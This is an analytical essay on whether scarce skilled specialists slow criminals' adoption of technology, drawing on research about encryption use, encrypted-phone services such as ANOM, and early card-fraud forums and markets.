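# Shortages of skilled people as a limit on how fast criminals adopt technology, and what AI changes

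## How a shortage of skilled people could slow a crime

Criminals, like other people, usually take up new technology some time after it appears. This adoption lag, measured from a technology's public availability to its routine use by ordinary offenders, has often lasted years, even when the technology cost little and misusing it was obviously profitable. Criminals have used encryption, online card payment, networks of hijacked computers and cryptocurrency for long enough that this use can be studied. AI models that write text and code are a more recent addition, dating from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

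Criminals' delay in adopting new technology seems odd, because they need no licence to use it and gain most by moving before banks, police and software companies have adjusted.

One explanation for why criminals are slow to adopt a technology is a shortage of skilled people. Somebody has to build the tool, adapt it to the crime and keep it running, and few of the people who can do this will work for criminals. A specialist here means a person with a scarce skill that a crime needs, such as a malware author, a secure-phone engineer or a professional launderer. If a shortage of specialists limits how much of a crime offenders can commit, specialists are the crime's binding constraint, and offenders cannot commit more of it by adding other inputs.

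The rival explanation is that most crime needs little technical skill and that other things hold it back. In *A "sophisticated attack"?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that reports present almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and they explain the incentives for describing very ordinary events this way. Even where a crime needs programmers, it also needs other people. Lusthaus (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, and any of these could be the group in short supply.

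Suppose a fraud ring steals 1,000 card numbers a week but can cash out only 50, because it has too few money mules (people whose accounts or identities are used to move criminal money). Cashing out means turning stolen data, access or cryptocurrency into money the offender can spend. A better hacker might double the theft to 2,000 numbers, but the ring would still cash out only 50. An AI model that writes malware would not help this ring either, although it would help a gang that lacks a malware author.

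### The choice facing a specialist

Why would skilled people stay away from profitable crime? Hui and Zhou (2020), in *The Economics of Hacking*, model the decision with an inequality that goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. A hacker offends if

(1 − p) × U_c1 + p × U_c2 > U_nc

Here p is the probability of arrest and conviction. U_c1 is the value to the hacker of committing the crime and getting away with it, U_c2 the value of committing it and being punished, and U_nc the value of staying out of crime. For a competent programmer, U_nc includes a programmer's salary. A better legal job raises U_nc, so fewer programmers will find the left-hand side larger.

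In Hui and Zhou's analysis of the whole market, hackers who expected low returns from crime leave it when legal work becomes more attractive. The amount of hacking falls, and the return to those who continue rises.

A shortage of specialists does not prove that good jobs kept them out of crime, because a higher chance of arrest also reduces the number of willing hackers. But arrest is a risk for every offender, skilled or not, while a software salary attracts only people who can write software. The labour explanation therefore holds only if skilled people are more reluctant to break the law than everyone else, or if there are so few of them that ordinary reluctance leaves almost none willing.

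### Skill and ability

A shortage of skilled people matters less once others can use their knowledge. In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person knows how to do, from ability, which is what that person can do with the tools available. He argues that the two words meant the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them.

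Schneier illustrates the earlier situation with L0pht, a group of seven hackers from Cambridge, Massachusetts, who testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on 19 May 1998. The chairman asked whether they could make the Internet unusable for the entire nation within 30 minutes. Their spokesman, who used the name Mudge, replied that one of them could do it with just a few packets of data. Schneier calls the claim partly real and partly bravado. Mudge also said that the group had given the Department of Defense information for an investigation of such attacks, and that most of it was already public. Outsiders lacked the practice of the members, who had each spent well over a decade learning about networks, cryptography, operating systems and electronics.

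That is weaker evidence of a skills shortage than it seems. The knowledge was public and very few people could use it, but taking down the whole Internet would have earned a criminal nothing, so a lack of motive could explain just as well why nobody did it.

L0pht had meanwhile written a program, L0phtCrack, that exploited weaknesses in how Microsoft's Windows NT protected passwords. According to the testimony, the program could uncover a password in days, sometimes hours, though security experts had said this would take thousands of years. Military, government and corporate security staff used it to test their own passwords, and they needed far less knowledge to run it than L0pht had needed to write it.

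Hackers scornfully called people who depended on other people's programs "script kiddies". These people understood little about computers or security, but as attack tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, an older report of a talk by Schneier, compares running an attack script to firing a pistol, which a 15-year-old can do without knowing any ballistics. An exotic attack is difficult only for the first person to carry it out, because everyone afterwards runs that person's script.

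Packaging means turning a specialist's skill into a product or service that people without the skill can use. Its commercial form, crime-as-a-service, is the sale or rental of ready-made parts of a crime to other offenders. *Plug and Prey?*, a 2018 study of online anonymous markets, describes how specialized suppliers lower the barriers to entry by letting aspiring criminals outsource what they cannot do themselves. It also examines which parts of a crime suppliers have managed to sell and which they have not. The unsold parts matter because a package for one step does not relieve a shortage of skilled people at another.

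*Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) charted a widening gap between the sophistication of attacks and the technical knowledge of intruders. It also reported that the CERT Coordination Center, which the US defence research agency founded in 1988 to coordinate responses to Internet attacks, handled 6 incidents in 1988 and 52,658 in 2001. The increase can't all be credited to ready-made tools. The count would have risen steeply even if the tools had not changed, because the Internet had grown to roughly 150 million host computers by 2002, which meant far more targets and far more people in a position to attack them.

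Schneier also argues that skilled people seldom offend because their long training instils a moral code along with the skill. Doctors know how to poison and bridge engineers know how to bring a bridge down, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. People who get the ability from a tool skip the training and may never acquire the code. The essay offers no data, and selection could produce the same pattern, because people who complete ten years of training are probably more patient than the typical offender and have more to lose. On either account, few people have both the skill and the willingness to offend, and higher pay may do little to change that. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap between skill and ability faster than earlier tools did.

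### Where specialists matter in the growth of a crime

A crime can depend on specialists at one stage of its growth and hardly need them at another. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and follows it through six stages, from the conditions that make a new crime possible to the limits on its growth. The right-hand column of the table below applies the labour explanation to each stage.

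| Stage | What decides it | What a specialist could change |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Whether the infrastructure that the crime relies on exists | Little: nobody can rob online accounts before people open them |
| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer must have before the first offence | Much, if newcomers must write their own software |
| Pathways to scale | How one successful offence becomes thousands | Much, if growth depends on automation |
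| Bottlenecks | Which input runs out as the crime grows | Much if the missing input is skill, nothing if it is money mules or trust |
| Weak defenders | Why victims, companies and police fail to stop it | Less than elsewhere, since poor defences reduce the skill an attack requires |
| Saturation | What finally ends the growth | Little, if offenders have run out of victims or compete for the same ones |

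Attackers did not need a specialist when defences were weak. At the 1998 hearing, Mudge told the senators that selling insecure software was cheaper and easier than securing it, and that manufacturers bore no liability. Senator Collins mentioned a recent break-in at the Department of Defense by "relatively unsophisticated kids".

Entry and scale should be considered separately because some specialists' work is easier to copy than others'. A malware author can write a program once for a thousand customers to run, but a launderer has to handle each new sum of money, which uses up time and contacts that other clients then can't have. One willing malware author might therefore end a shortage for a whole class of offenders, while one willing launderer would ease it only slightly.

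A criminal group may lack skilled people because it lacks the money to hire them. In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper summarising their paper, Anderson and colleagues point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares. It must pay for new products out of its profits, like a technology startup with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". If a new crime needs a good engineer for a year before it earns anything, a legitimate startup in the same position would borrow the salary, but the gang goes without the engineer. From outside, this looks just like a shortage of engineers, though a loan would have solved the problem.

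### The ordinary pace of adoption

Some delay needs no special explanation, because lawful inventions spread slowly as well. The standard account is the diffusion theory that Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s, which Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, apply to cybercrime. Plotted over time, the share of a population that has adopted an innovation forms an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. Rogers divided adopters into five groups by when they join:

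- Innovators, the first 2.5 percent, enjoy trying new things and tolerate uncertainty.
- Early adopters, the next 13.5 percent, choose more carefully, and their peers follow their opinions.
- The early majority, 34 percent, takes its cue from them.
- The late majority, another 34 percent, wants more evidence or some social pressure.
- Laggards, the last 16 percent, distrust anything that upsets their routines.

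The percentages are approximate, and the adoption curve is steeper for some innovations than others. On this scale, the adoption lag ends somewhere in the early majority, after roughly the first 16 percent of offenders have adopted the technology. Nobody has a census of offenders, so dating that point involves judgment.

Rogers also listed five perceived attributes of an innovation that affect how fast people adopt it: how clear its advantage is, how well it suits the adopter's needs and values, how complex it is, how easily people can try it out, and how visible its results are to others. Only complexity directly concerns skill. Several of the others also pose problems for criminals. For example, people who hide their methods give their peers little to observe. Dupont and colleagues add obstacles specific to crime, including a lack of trust between offenders, short-lived projects, and a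 hostile environment in which working efficiently often means working less safely.

The theory does suggest where to look for a skills shortage. Rogers broke each person's decision into five steps: learning about the innovation, forming an opinion of it, deciding whether to adopt it, putting it to use, and confirming or reversing the choice. If a lack of skill is the limit, many offenders should get stuck at the fourth step. They will have heard of the technology, want it, and be asking one another how to make it work. Offenders who have never heard of it, or who see no profit in it, are held back by something other than a lack of skill.

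### Signs that labour was the limit

Four signs would suggest that a shortage of specialists was the binding constraint on a particular crime. Each sign can also have other causes, so a convincing case needs more than one of them and some reason to discount the alternatives.

If a shortage of specialists slows adoption, adoption should rise when and where more specialists become available. That pattern alone would be weak evidence, because people also learn to write malware once it becomes profitable, and adoption and the number of specialists may both rise because more victims have come online. The best evidence would be a change in the supply of specialists that began outside crime, such as a collapse in legal programming jobs that left skilled people out of work while little else changed.

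If a crime depends on a few skilled people, losing one of them should stall it until a replacement is found. However, most known losses are arrests, which can also disrupt the crime by frightening customers and letting police seize servers. Hui and Zhou cite an estimate that international cooperation under the Convention on Cybercrime treaty cut distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with requests, by at least 11.8 percent. Deterrence could cause such a fall even if no specialist were arrested. They also cite research in which domestic enforcement moved attacks to other countries, which would look like a stall to someone watching only one country. Cases in which a specialist retires or falls out with a partner are a better test of how much losing a skilled person slows a crime, because the police are not involved.

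If many offenders wanted to commit a crime and lacked only the skill, adoption should rise sharply soon after the release of a product that supplies it. But adoption could also rise for other reasons. The product may be cheaper than earlier methods, and a seller with a reputation to protect can reassure buyers who trust nobody else in the market. In Rogers's terms, the product makes the crime less complex, but it also makes the crime easier to try and its results easier to see. A rush of novices would suggest that skill was the missing input, whereas experienced offenders who could have built the product themselves were probably paying to save time.

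Specialists should also earn a premium if their skills are scarce, but high pay can have other causes. The inequality above implies that a person who faces a greater risk of arrest needs a larger reward before crime is worthwhile, whatever that person's skill. Offenders may also pay extra for a partner who will not run off with the proceeds. Low pay does not show that skills are plentiful either, because some hackers do not work mainly for money and may charge less than buyers would pay. In a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers that Hui and Zhou cite, 36 percent said they hacked to advance network, software and computer capabilities and 34 percent to solve puzzles or challenges, while only 4 percent gave making money as their main motive. The survey is old, and hackers who answer questionnaires may not resemble professional criminals. The most useful comparison is between people in the same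 group who run similar risks and are similarly trusted, but differ mainly in skill.

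## Encryption from 1991: free software that few criminals could use well

Encryption is a good first test of the labour explanation because the tool cost nothing. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program that scrambles messages and files so that only a person with the right key can read them. *Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2021) calls it the first widely used form of end-to-end encryption, in which nobody between the sender and the recipient can read a message, including police who tap the line with a judge's permission.

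American officials expected many criminals to adopt such software. Louis Freeh, FBI director from 1993 to 2001, told a Senate committee that widespread strong encryption with no spare key for the authorities "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism" (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*).

### What investigators counted

Early in 1997, Denning and Baugh emailed computer-crime investigators a questionnaire about cases in which they had encountered encryption, and reported the results in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997). The FBI's computer forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5 to 6 percent of 2,000 cases in 1996, or a little over 100. From this, Denning and Baugh guessed that there were 250 to 500 such cases a year in the United States, growing by 50 to 100 percent annually.

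An informal survey six years after PGP's release found that encryption had stopped only a minority of the investigations reported to it. Suspects handed over the key, left it on a disk or picked a password that investigators could guess. Eric Thompson of AccessData, a company that recovered locked files, reported success 80 to 85 percent of the time with mass-market software, and said that 90 percent of systems broke somewhere other than in the encryption itself. Investigators could not report encrypted messages that they had never found, but the survey gives little sign that criminals' communications had generally become unreadable to them.

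The wiretap figures stayed low for much longer. Congress required the courts to report how often police met encryption on a criminal wiretap and how often it kept them from reading the messages. For 2001, the first year of counting, U.S. Courts recorded encryption on 16 taps, and it never kept police from reading the messages. *Wiretapping and Cryptography Today* (Blaze, 2011) reports that police met encryption on six of the 3,194 taps in 2010 and could again read the messages every time. Officials first reported being unable to read encrypted messages in the 2012 report, in which U.S. Courts listed four such cases.

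These counts understate how much encryption criminals used. Blaze, a computer scientist, points out that almost every mobile call in 2010 was encrypted over the air, but police tapped calls inside the phone company, where they were unencrypted. Officials evidently counted only encryption that got in their way. Blaze also calls the reporting spotty, and the figures leave out national security taps. They also fit poorly with Freeh's testimony that encryption had frustrated 5 intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reports that Amy Hess, the FBI's head of science and technology, admitted at a debate that year that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data". Still, even if the true number for 2010 was ten times the reported one, encryption would have hindered police on fewer than 2 percent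 of their taps, 19 years after PGP became available for free.

Investigators told Denning and Baugh that large criminal organisations made little use of encryption because it was difficult and took up staff time, and because these groups felt that their surroundings already kept the police out. Only the first reason concerns skill, and both are police officers' guesses about what the criminals were thinking.

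### What correct use asked of a person

PGP gives each user two keys. Other people use the public key to lock messages to that user, and only the private key unlocks them. A trafficker who wants to receive secret mail must create the pair, hand out the public key and guard the private one. To write to a partner, the trafficker must get the partner's public key and check that it is genuine, because a detective could publish a key under the partner's name and read whatever arrived. The trafficker must also keep a backup of the private key and remember the pass phrase that protects it.

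Everyone in the conversation has to do all this. If nine members of a gang encrypt every message and the tenth quotes those messages in an unencrypted email, the police can read them. The gang can't undo the mistake, because once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, they can't know who has seen it.

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary people could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0. They recruited twelve experienced email users, aged 20 to 49, all with at least some college education and none able to explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send a signed and encrypted copy of a secret itinerary to five colleagues. The participants had 90 minutes, the printed manuals, and a tester who played the colleagues and answered emails.

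Four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Eleven worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of these encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues could not open it. Another created a key pair for each colleague instead of asking for the colleagues' own keys. Only three participants worried about whether the keys they had downloaded were genuine.

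The test measured a first attempt by people working alone, and criminals facing prison would presumably spend more than 90 minutes on the problem. But PGP 5.0 had buttons and icons designed to help beginners, and both people in a conversation have to use the software correctly. If one person in three succeeds, and the two correspondents do not help each other, about one pair in nine will manage to exchange messages. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015) tested pairs of people using Mailvelope, a newer program based on PGP, and nine of the ten pairs failed. According to BuzzFeed News, only one of those nine got as far as exchanging keys, and one participant said he would have given up after five minutes and phoned.

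Denning and Baugh reported that most of the paedophiles and computer hackers in their cases did know enough to install and use PGP. But using it did not guarantee safety. Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected mobster, protected his files with PGP, and FBI agents secretly installed a device that recorded his keystrokes, including his pass phrase.

### Sellers who had a reason to learn

By 2015 PGP had become normal in at least one criminal trade. Hansa was an online market where people sold drugs, stolen card details and malware for bitcoin from 2015 to 2017. Dutch police secretly took it over in June 2017, ran it for a month, and later let researchers study its database. *Risky Business?* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021) found that only five of the 1,733 sellers had no PGP key on their profile.

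The database also contains a rough test of whether sellers could use their keys, which is harder than listing them. Hansa offered sellers an optional second login step that required them to decrypt a short text with their private key. Of the sellers, 1,049 (60.5 percent) had switched it on, so they could at least decrypt a message. Decrypting is not the hardest part of using encryption, since four of the five volunteers who got that far in Whitten and Tygar's test managed it. Sellers also had tutorials, which circulated widely on criminal forums, and far more than the test's 90 minutes to practise. People who could not cope with the technology had probably never opened a shop on Hansa.

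If skill had decided who was careful, the sellers of malware and stolen data should have been the most careful of all. They were not. The researchers sorted sellers by what and how much they sold:

| Type of seller | Number | Switched on the second lock | Sent earnings straight to a traceable exchange or wallet service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drug sellers | 110 | 82% | 23 of 109 |
| Established drug sellers | 509 | 71% | 57 of 505 |
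| Small sellers, mostly of drugs | 988 | 55% | 38 of 716 |
| Sellers of fraud-related goods | 103 | 44% | 20 of 98 |
| Most successful sellers of digital goods | 23 | 57% | 11 of 23 |

Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg suggest that drug sellers were more careful because they saw more risk, since sentences are heavier and a parcel leaves evidence that a file doesn't. They also acknowledge that drug sellers, who earned about $32 million of the market's $33 million, could have hired experts to handle their security. The traceable payments are harder to explain by a lack of skill or money. The largest drug sellers were careful with their accounts, yet about a fifth of them moved bitcoin directly to companies that would have to name them if a court asked. Perhaps they wrongly believed bitcoin was untraceable.

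Buyers had less at stake than sellers and took much less care. Only 12.1 percent had a PGP key. A buyer could encrypt an address without one, using the seller's public key, but many relied on the market's automatic encryption instead. When the police took over the market, they turned that encryption off and collected buyers' names and street addresses.

### Hiring the skill, then renting it

In the 1990s, some criminals who could not manage encryption themselves paid someone who could. Denning and Baugh were told that Dutch organised crime groups had hired hackers to handle their encryption, whereas the Italian mafia had simply downloaded PGP.

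The best-known specialist of this kind was Christian Rodriguez, a young Colombian technician who built a private encrypted phone network for Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, head of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. The FBI reached Rodriguez through an undercover agent, and in 2011 he began to cooperate and gave the bureau the means to decrypt the calls. He testified at Guzmán's trial in New York in January 2019, where the jury heard recordings of Guzmán doing business.

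Few gangs could afford a private engineer. Companies such as Phantom Secure, EncroChat and Sky Global, the maker of Sky ECC, packaged the same kind of skill into a finished product, a phone with encrypted messaging installed and everything that might leak information removed. Customers no longer had to know what an encryption key was. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) notes that EncroChat and its successors mostly adapted existing technology, and that independent producers, rather than established crime groups, built them for the criminal market.

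Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold modified BlackBerry phones until the FBI shut it down in 2018. Its chief executive went to prison for nine years and had to forfeit $80 million in proceeds. EncroChat, which European police broke into in 2020, had about 60,000 users, who paid roughly €1,500 for six months of service.

The FBI then ran an encrypted phone service of its own. An informant in the Phantom Secure case had been helping to develop a new phone, ANOM, and, according to Criminal Legal News's *Inside Look at Operation Trojan Shield*, gave the prototype to the bureau. Criminals who didn't know the FBI was involved distributed the phones to other criminals. Six months of use cost about $1,700 in the United States, according to court papers cited by Courthouse News. Software on each phone sent a copy of every message to a server that passed it on to the FBI. The U.S. Attorney's Office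 for the Southern District of California, in *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* (2021), reported that more than 12,000 devices had been sold to over 300 syndicates, and that the operation had collected 27 million messages and led to 800 arrests. The number of arrests had reached about 1,200 by February 2025, according to the same office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*.

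ANOM had 3,000 active users until the authorities dismantled a competitor, Sky Global, in March 2021, and about 9,000 by June, Corder, Perry and Spagat reported. This growth is strong evidence of demand for a ready-made product. But many of the extra 6,000 users had presumably just lost their Sky phones, so it is weak evidence that such products brought encryption to new people. It also does not suggest that losing a supplier held offenders up for long. Sellers were easy to find, and ANOM's distributors discussed the weaknesses of at least two rival brands. Honest sellers were harder to identify, and this distrust between offenders extends well beyond phones.

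### One supplier, one point of failure

People who use PGP on their own computers each hold a separate private key. Police who seize one key can read only the messages sent to its owner. A secure-phone company, by contrast, writes the software for every handset and runs the servers that all the messages pass through. Anyone who controls the company, or finds a flaw in its system, can read all its customers' messages.

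Hartel and van Wegberg describe how investigators gained access to encrypted phone services. Investigators hacked EncroChat after its administrators made mistakes. At Sky ECC, they allegedly posed as resellers and tampered with handsets before delivery. With other services, a court order to the administrators was enough. Guzmán's network had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because one frightened employee could give investigators access to all of it.

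Customers could do little to protect themselves, because checking whether a phone really keeps messages private takes much the same knowledge as building it. A buyer with that knowledge has less reason to pay $1,700. PGP's users could not check their software either, but its source code was available in print, so independent experts could look for faults on everybody's behalf. Nobody did this for ANOM, and its users took one another's word that it was safe.

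Selling mainly to criminals also made the companies easier to target legally. Dutch police could act against a whole company because they had good reason to suspect it served offenders. They had no such grounds against a messaging service with a billion ordinary users.

### Encryption that came with the phone

Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997 that special encryption programs would matter less than the encryption that software companies built into their main products. They thought many criminals would use what was built in rather than bother to install a separate program. In April 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people without requiring them to find a key or read a manual.

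The wiretap counts changed in the same year. The 2015 figures below come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The federal part of the 2016 figures comes from *Wiretap Reports* (2017) on the blog Chesbro on Security, which reprinted the official text.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Share | Police could not read | Source |
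|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | 11 | The Intercept |
| 2016 | about 3,170 | 125 | 4% | 101 | U.S. Courts; Chesbro on Security |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 14% | 438 | U.S. Courts |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% | 425 | U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 | U.S. Courts |

WhatsApp can't explain the whole rise. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011 without producing a similar jump, and officials may have begun to fill in the forms differently. After 2019 the share grew mainly because police tapped fewer lines. The true share is also uncertain, since prosecutors filed no data on 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025. But the number of taps on which police encountered encryption rose fortyfold in ten years, and they could read very few of them. In 1997 they had usually found a way around the encryption. Officials have now raised the old worry again,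 with better evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) describes them citing end-to-end encryption as a barrier to evidence that a court has allowed them to collect.

On these figures, criminals took about 25 years to adopt encrypted messaging, and they did so without the help of any criminal specialist. Use took off once encryption became the default, which meant that offenders no longer needed skill to encrypt or enough interest to look for it. The rise is consistent with the labour explanation, but the wiretap counts don't distinguish offenders who had been unable to encrypt from those who had not bothered.

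Dutch court records suggest that the second group was large. Hartel and van Wegberg searched the criminal judgments that district courts published from 2015 to 2020, and found 2,390 in which offenders had used WhatsApp and 439 in which they had used PGP, usually on a special phone. They write that people chose WhatsApp because it was free and everyone they wanted to reach already used it, and that most did not seem to care about its encryption. In a sample of the WhatsApp judgments, 9 percent were mainly about drugs, compared with 53 percent of the PGP judgments. Drug traffickers, the ones who paid for secrecy, had the most to gain from it because they plan together over long periods and face long sentences.

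Offenders who did without encryption may have lost less than the forecasts implied. Courts convicted 93.4 percent of PGP users, 94.8 percent of WhatsApp users and 91.9 percent of a comparison group that had used neither, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. An encrypted phone still reveals its location to nearby cell towers, and in one case this placed two suspects on the same drive from Eindhoven to Amsterdam. The study covers only cases that reached court, so it misses any in which encryption worked so well that prosecutors had no case to bring.

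Buyers of secure phones are still the most likely example of a real shortage of skill, since they clearly wanted secrecy and paid someone else to provide it. But ANOM's customers paid $1,700 for six months of service when WhatsApp already offered end-to-end encryption for free. They must have wanted something more, such as the ability to have a seized phone wiped remotely, or a network that they believed no company would open to the police. A lack of skill is a more convincing explanation for Phantom Secure's earlier customers, who bought before easy free alternatives were common.

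## Card fraud from about 2000: finding, testing and teaching partners

Carding is the theft, sale and fraudulent use of payment card data. It usually needs several people, many of whom never meet, whereas the buyer of a secure phone had to trust only one company. Someone who steals ten thousand card numbers from a shop's computers may need a partner to get money out of the accounts, and that partner may rely on the thief for card numbers. Each has good reason to expect the other to cheat.

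### From theft to purchase

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) documents the early trade on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of public chat rooms. Between January and August 2006, the researchers logged more than 13 million messages in channels where people advertised stolen cards, bank logins, hijacked computers and their own services.

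A stolen card number passed through several hands. A thief got it by tricking the cardholder with a fake bank message (phishing), breaking into a merchant's database, or copying the card's magnetic stripe during a payment. A vendor sold it, and a checker tested whether the bank had cancelled it. Some buyers then ordered goods online and sent them to a "drop", an address that somebody else in the scheme provided. Others put the stripe data on a counterfeit card and used it in a shop. If the thief had stolen an account login instead, a "cashier" turned the account balance into money, sometimes with help from a "confirmer", who posed as the account holder on the telephone.

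| Role | What the work required | Sign of how scarce it was |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Technical skill for break-ins, less for phishing | About 400 new, plausible card numbers a day appeared openly in the 2006 chat logs |
| Vendor | Contacts and a reputation | Anyone could advertise, but most nicknames were active for less than 40 minutes |
| Checker | Programming | One service led the trade for years |
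| Cashier | Accounts and helpers, often little technical skill | Asked for 8 to 50 percent of the value |
| Confirmer | A convincing voice | Advertisements specified a man or a woman |
| Drop | An address | An early study listed drops among the services most in demand |

The cashiers' fees come from a 2008 price list by the security company Symantec, which Herley and Florêncio (2009) reproduce in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. On the same list, a card number with its security code cost between $0.50 and $12, so cashiers took the largest visible share. But Lusthaus, who interviewed almost 250 investigators, security professionals and former offenders, found that some kinds of cashing out take almost no technical ability, so the cashiers' fees may have reflected risk and trustworthiness more than skill.

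The advertisements give a slightly different picture. In a sample of 3,789 messages that Franklin and colleagues labelled by hand, the most common service advertisement came from cashiers offering to work, though nobody could tell which of them were genuine. Requests for phishers, and for people to buy goods with stolen cards, were more common than offers of those services. That hints at a shortage of phishers and buyers, although the difference may depend on a handful of messages.

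### The first forums

Profit-driven hackers in the 1990s mostly worked alone, according to Lusthaus. Around 2000 they began to move from chat channels to forums, which kept old posts. One former offender told him that chat had left no record for judging a buyer or seller. On a forum, a newcomer could read what earlier customers had written about a vendor, and a vendor who had dealt honestly for a year had a reputation to protect.

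Rolfe's *The hidden history of cyber-crime forums which monetise card data* describes CarderPlanet, a mainly Russian-language forum founded in 2001, as the model for later forums. Its English-language counterpart, Shadowcrew, had 4,000 members, according to Secret Service figures in the magazine Baseline. Both forums had closed by the end of 2004. The American indictment against Shadowcrew, which Flashpoint reprints, describes a hierarchy of administrators, moderators and approved vendors. Members could find a person for each step of a fraud without already knowing anyone in the trade.

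Carding became an ordinary criminal trade about five years after online shops began taking cards in the mid-1990s. The forums probably helped end that delay by bringing together people who already had the skills. The forums needed little new technology, since lawful discussion boards worked in much the same way. But online shopping was growing quickly in the same years, and the additional targets would have attracted more offenders even without CarderPlanet.

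### Why honest sellers withdraw

Carders use the word "ripper" for someone who takes the money and delivers nothing or worthless data. A buyer can't tell a ripper from a capable seller in advance. Even a genuine card number may not work, because the seller can sell it to five other people, who will all try to use it first. A picture of a bank balance proves little, since anyone can alter one. Some phishing software on sale secretly sent the data it collected back to its author.

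Herley and Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, explain the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose the quality of a product, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every item could be sold to the benefit of both. If buyers can't see the quality, only sellers whose items are worth less than the price, p, will offer them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 times that, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price drives away the sellers of the best remaining items, which makes the new price too high as well, and this repeats until nobody trades.

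Real markets rarely collapse so completely, and Herley and Florêncio treat the cheating in carding channels as a tax on each purchase. Their example starts from a survey in which the typical victim of card fraud lost $350. If banks block 90 percent of attempted fraud, a working stolen card is worth about $35 to a criminal. Let the asking price be $3.50, and suppose that buyers insist on doubling their money. If a fraction q of the sellers are rippers, then

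35 × (1 − q) − 3.50 = 3.50

which gives q = 0.8. Of every 1,000 cards sold, 800 are worthless. Genuine sellers receive $700, rippers receive $2,800, and buyers end up $3,500 ahead.

The 80 percent figure is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption about banks. If banks blocked 98 percent of the fraud, a working card would be worth $7 and the same equation would give no rippers. Low card prices therefore can't show how common cheating was or whether cashiers were scarce. A cashier who took half of $350 would still leave $175 for everyone else, so cashiers' fees alone could not push the price down to a few dollars. Bank controls and cheating must account for most of the gap, unless the cashiers' advertised fees were themselves bait.

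Franklin and colleagues had put a much higher value on the same kind of market. They found 87,143 different card numbers that passed a basic validity check, multiplied them by a median reported loss of $427.50, and got more than $37 million. Adding posted account balances brought the total to over $93 million. Those balances included $15.9 million in mortgages, which are normally debts and no use to a thief. They warned that the total probably overstated what the posted data could yield, but thought that traders might have much more data they hadn't posted.

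The logs don't include the private messages in which deals were made. Herley and Florêncio point out that no study of these markets had confirmed a single sale. The advertisements show how hard people were trying to make money, but they are a poor guide to how much people made. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007) praised the data but noted that the researchers had not explained how they chose the channels.

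On dishonesty, though, the 2006 logs support Herley and Florêncio. The administrators ran a program that supposedly looked up a card's credit limit. Franklin and colleagues examined the source code of one such program and found that it looked up nothing. They suspected that the administrators used it to collect the card numbers traders entered. Traders entered 25,696 different numbers, about a quarter of all those in the logs, and kept doing so for months, which suggests a steady supply of newcomers. Franklin and colleagues proposed that defenders could ruin the market by posing as trusted vendors and delivering nothing, but Herley and Florêncio replied that the criminals were already doing this to one another.

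They concluded that there were two tiers. Organised groups worked only with partners who had delivered before, and so avoided the tax, while newcomers and cheats met in the open channels. A skilled newcomer's main difficulty was reaching the upper tier. A gang that complained of a lack of good people might have had many within reach online but no safe way to identify them.

### Reputation, escrow and vetting

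Offenders in later markets found ways to reduce the cheating. The simplest was to keep working with the same people and ask them for introductions, but this limits an offender to a small circle. Forums helped offenders look beyond that circle by providing customer reviews, ratings and "verified vendor" labels. One former malware dealer told Lusthaus about hiring a programmer with an excellent reputation, whom he had found on a forum. The programmer asked for 30 percent of an $8,000 fee in advance, and the dealer sent the full $8,000.

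For larger deals, a respected member could act as escrow, holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrived. Lusthaus reports a usual commission of 3 to 5 percent, or $900 to $1,500 on a $30,000 database. Krebs on Security (2018) says that escrow could add considerably to the price, but it would still cost far less than trading in a market where most sellers were cheats. Escrow holders had spent years building a reputation that one theft would have destroyed.

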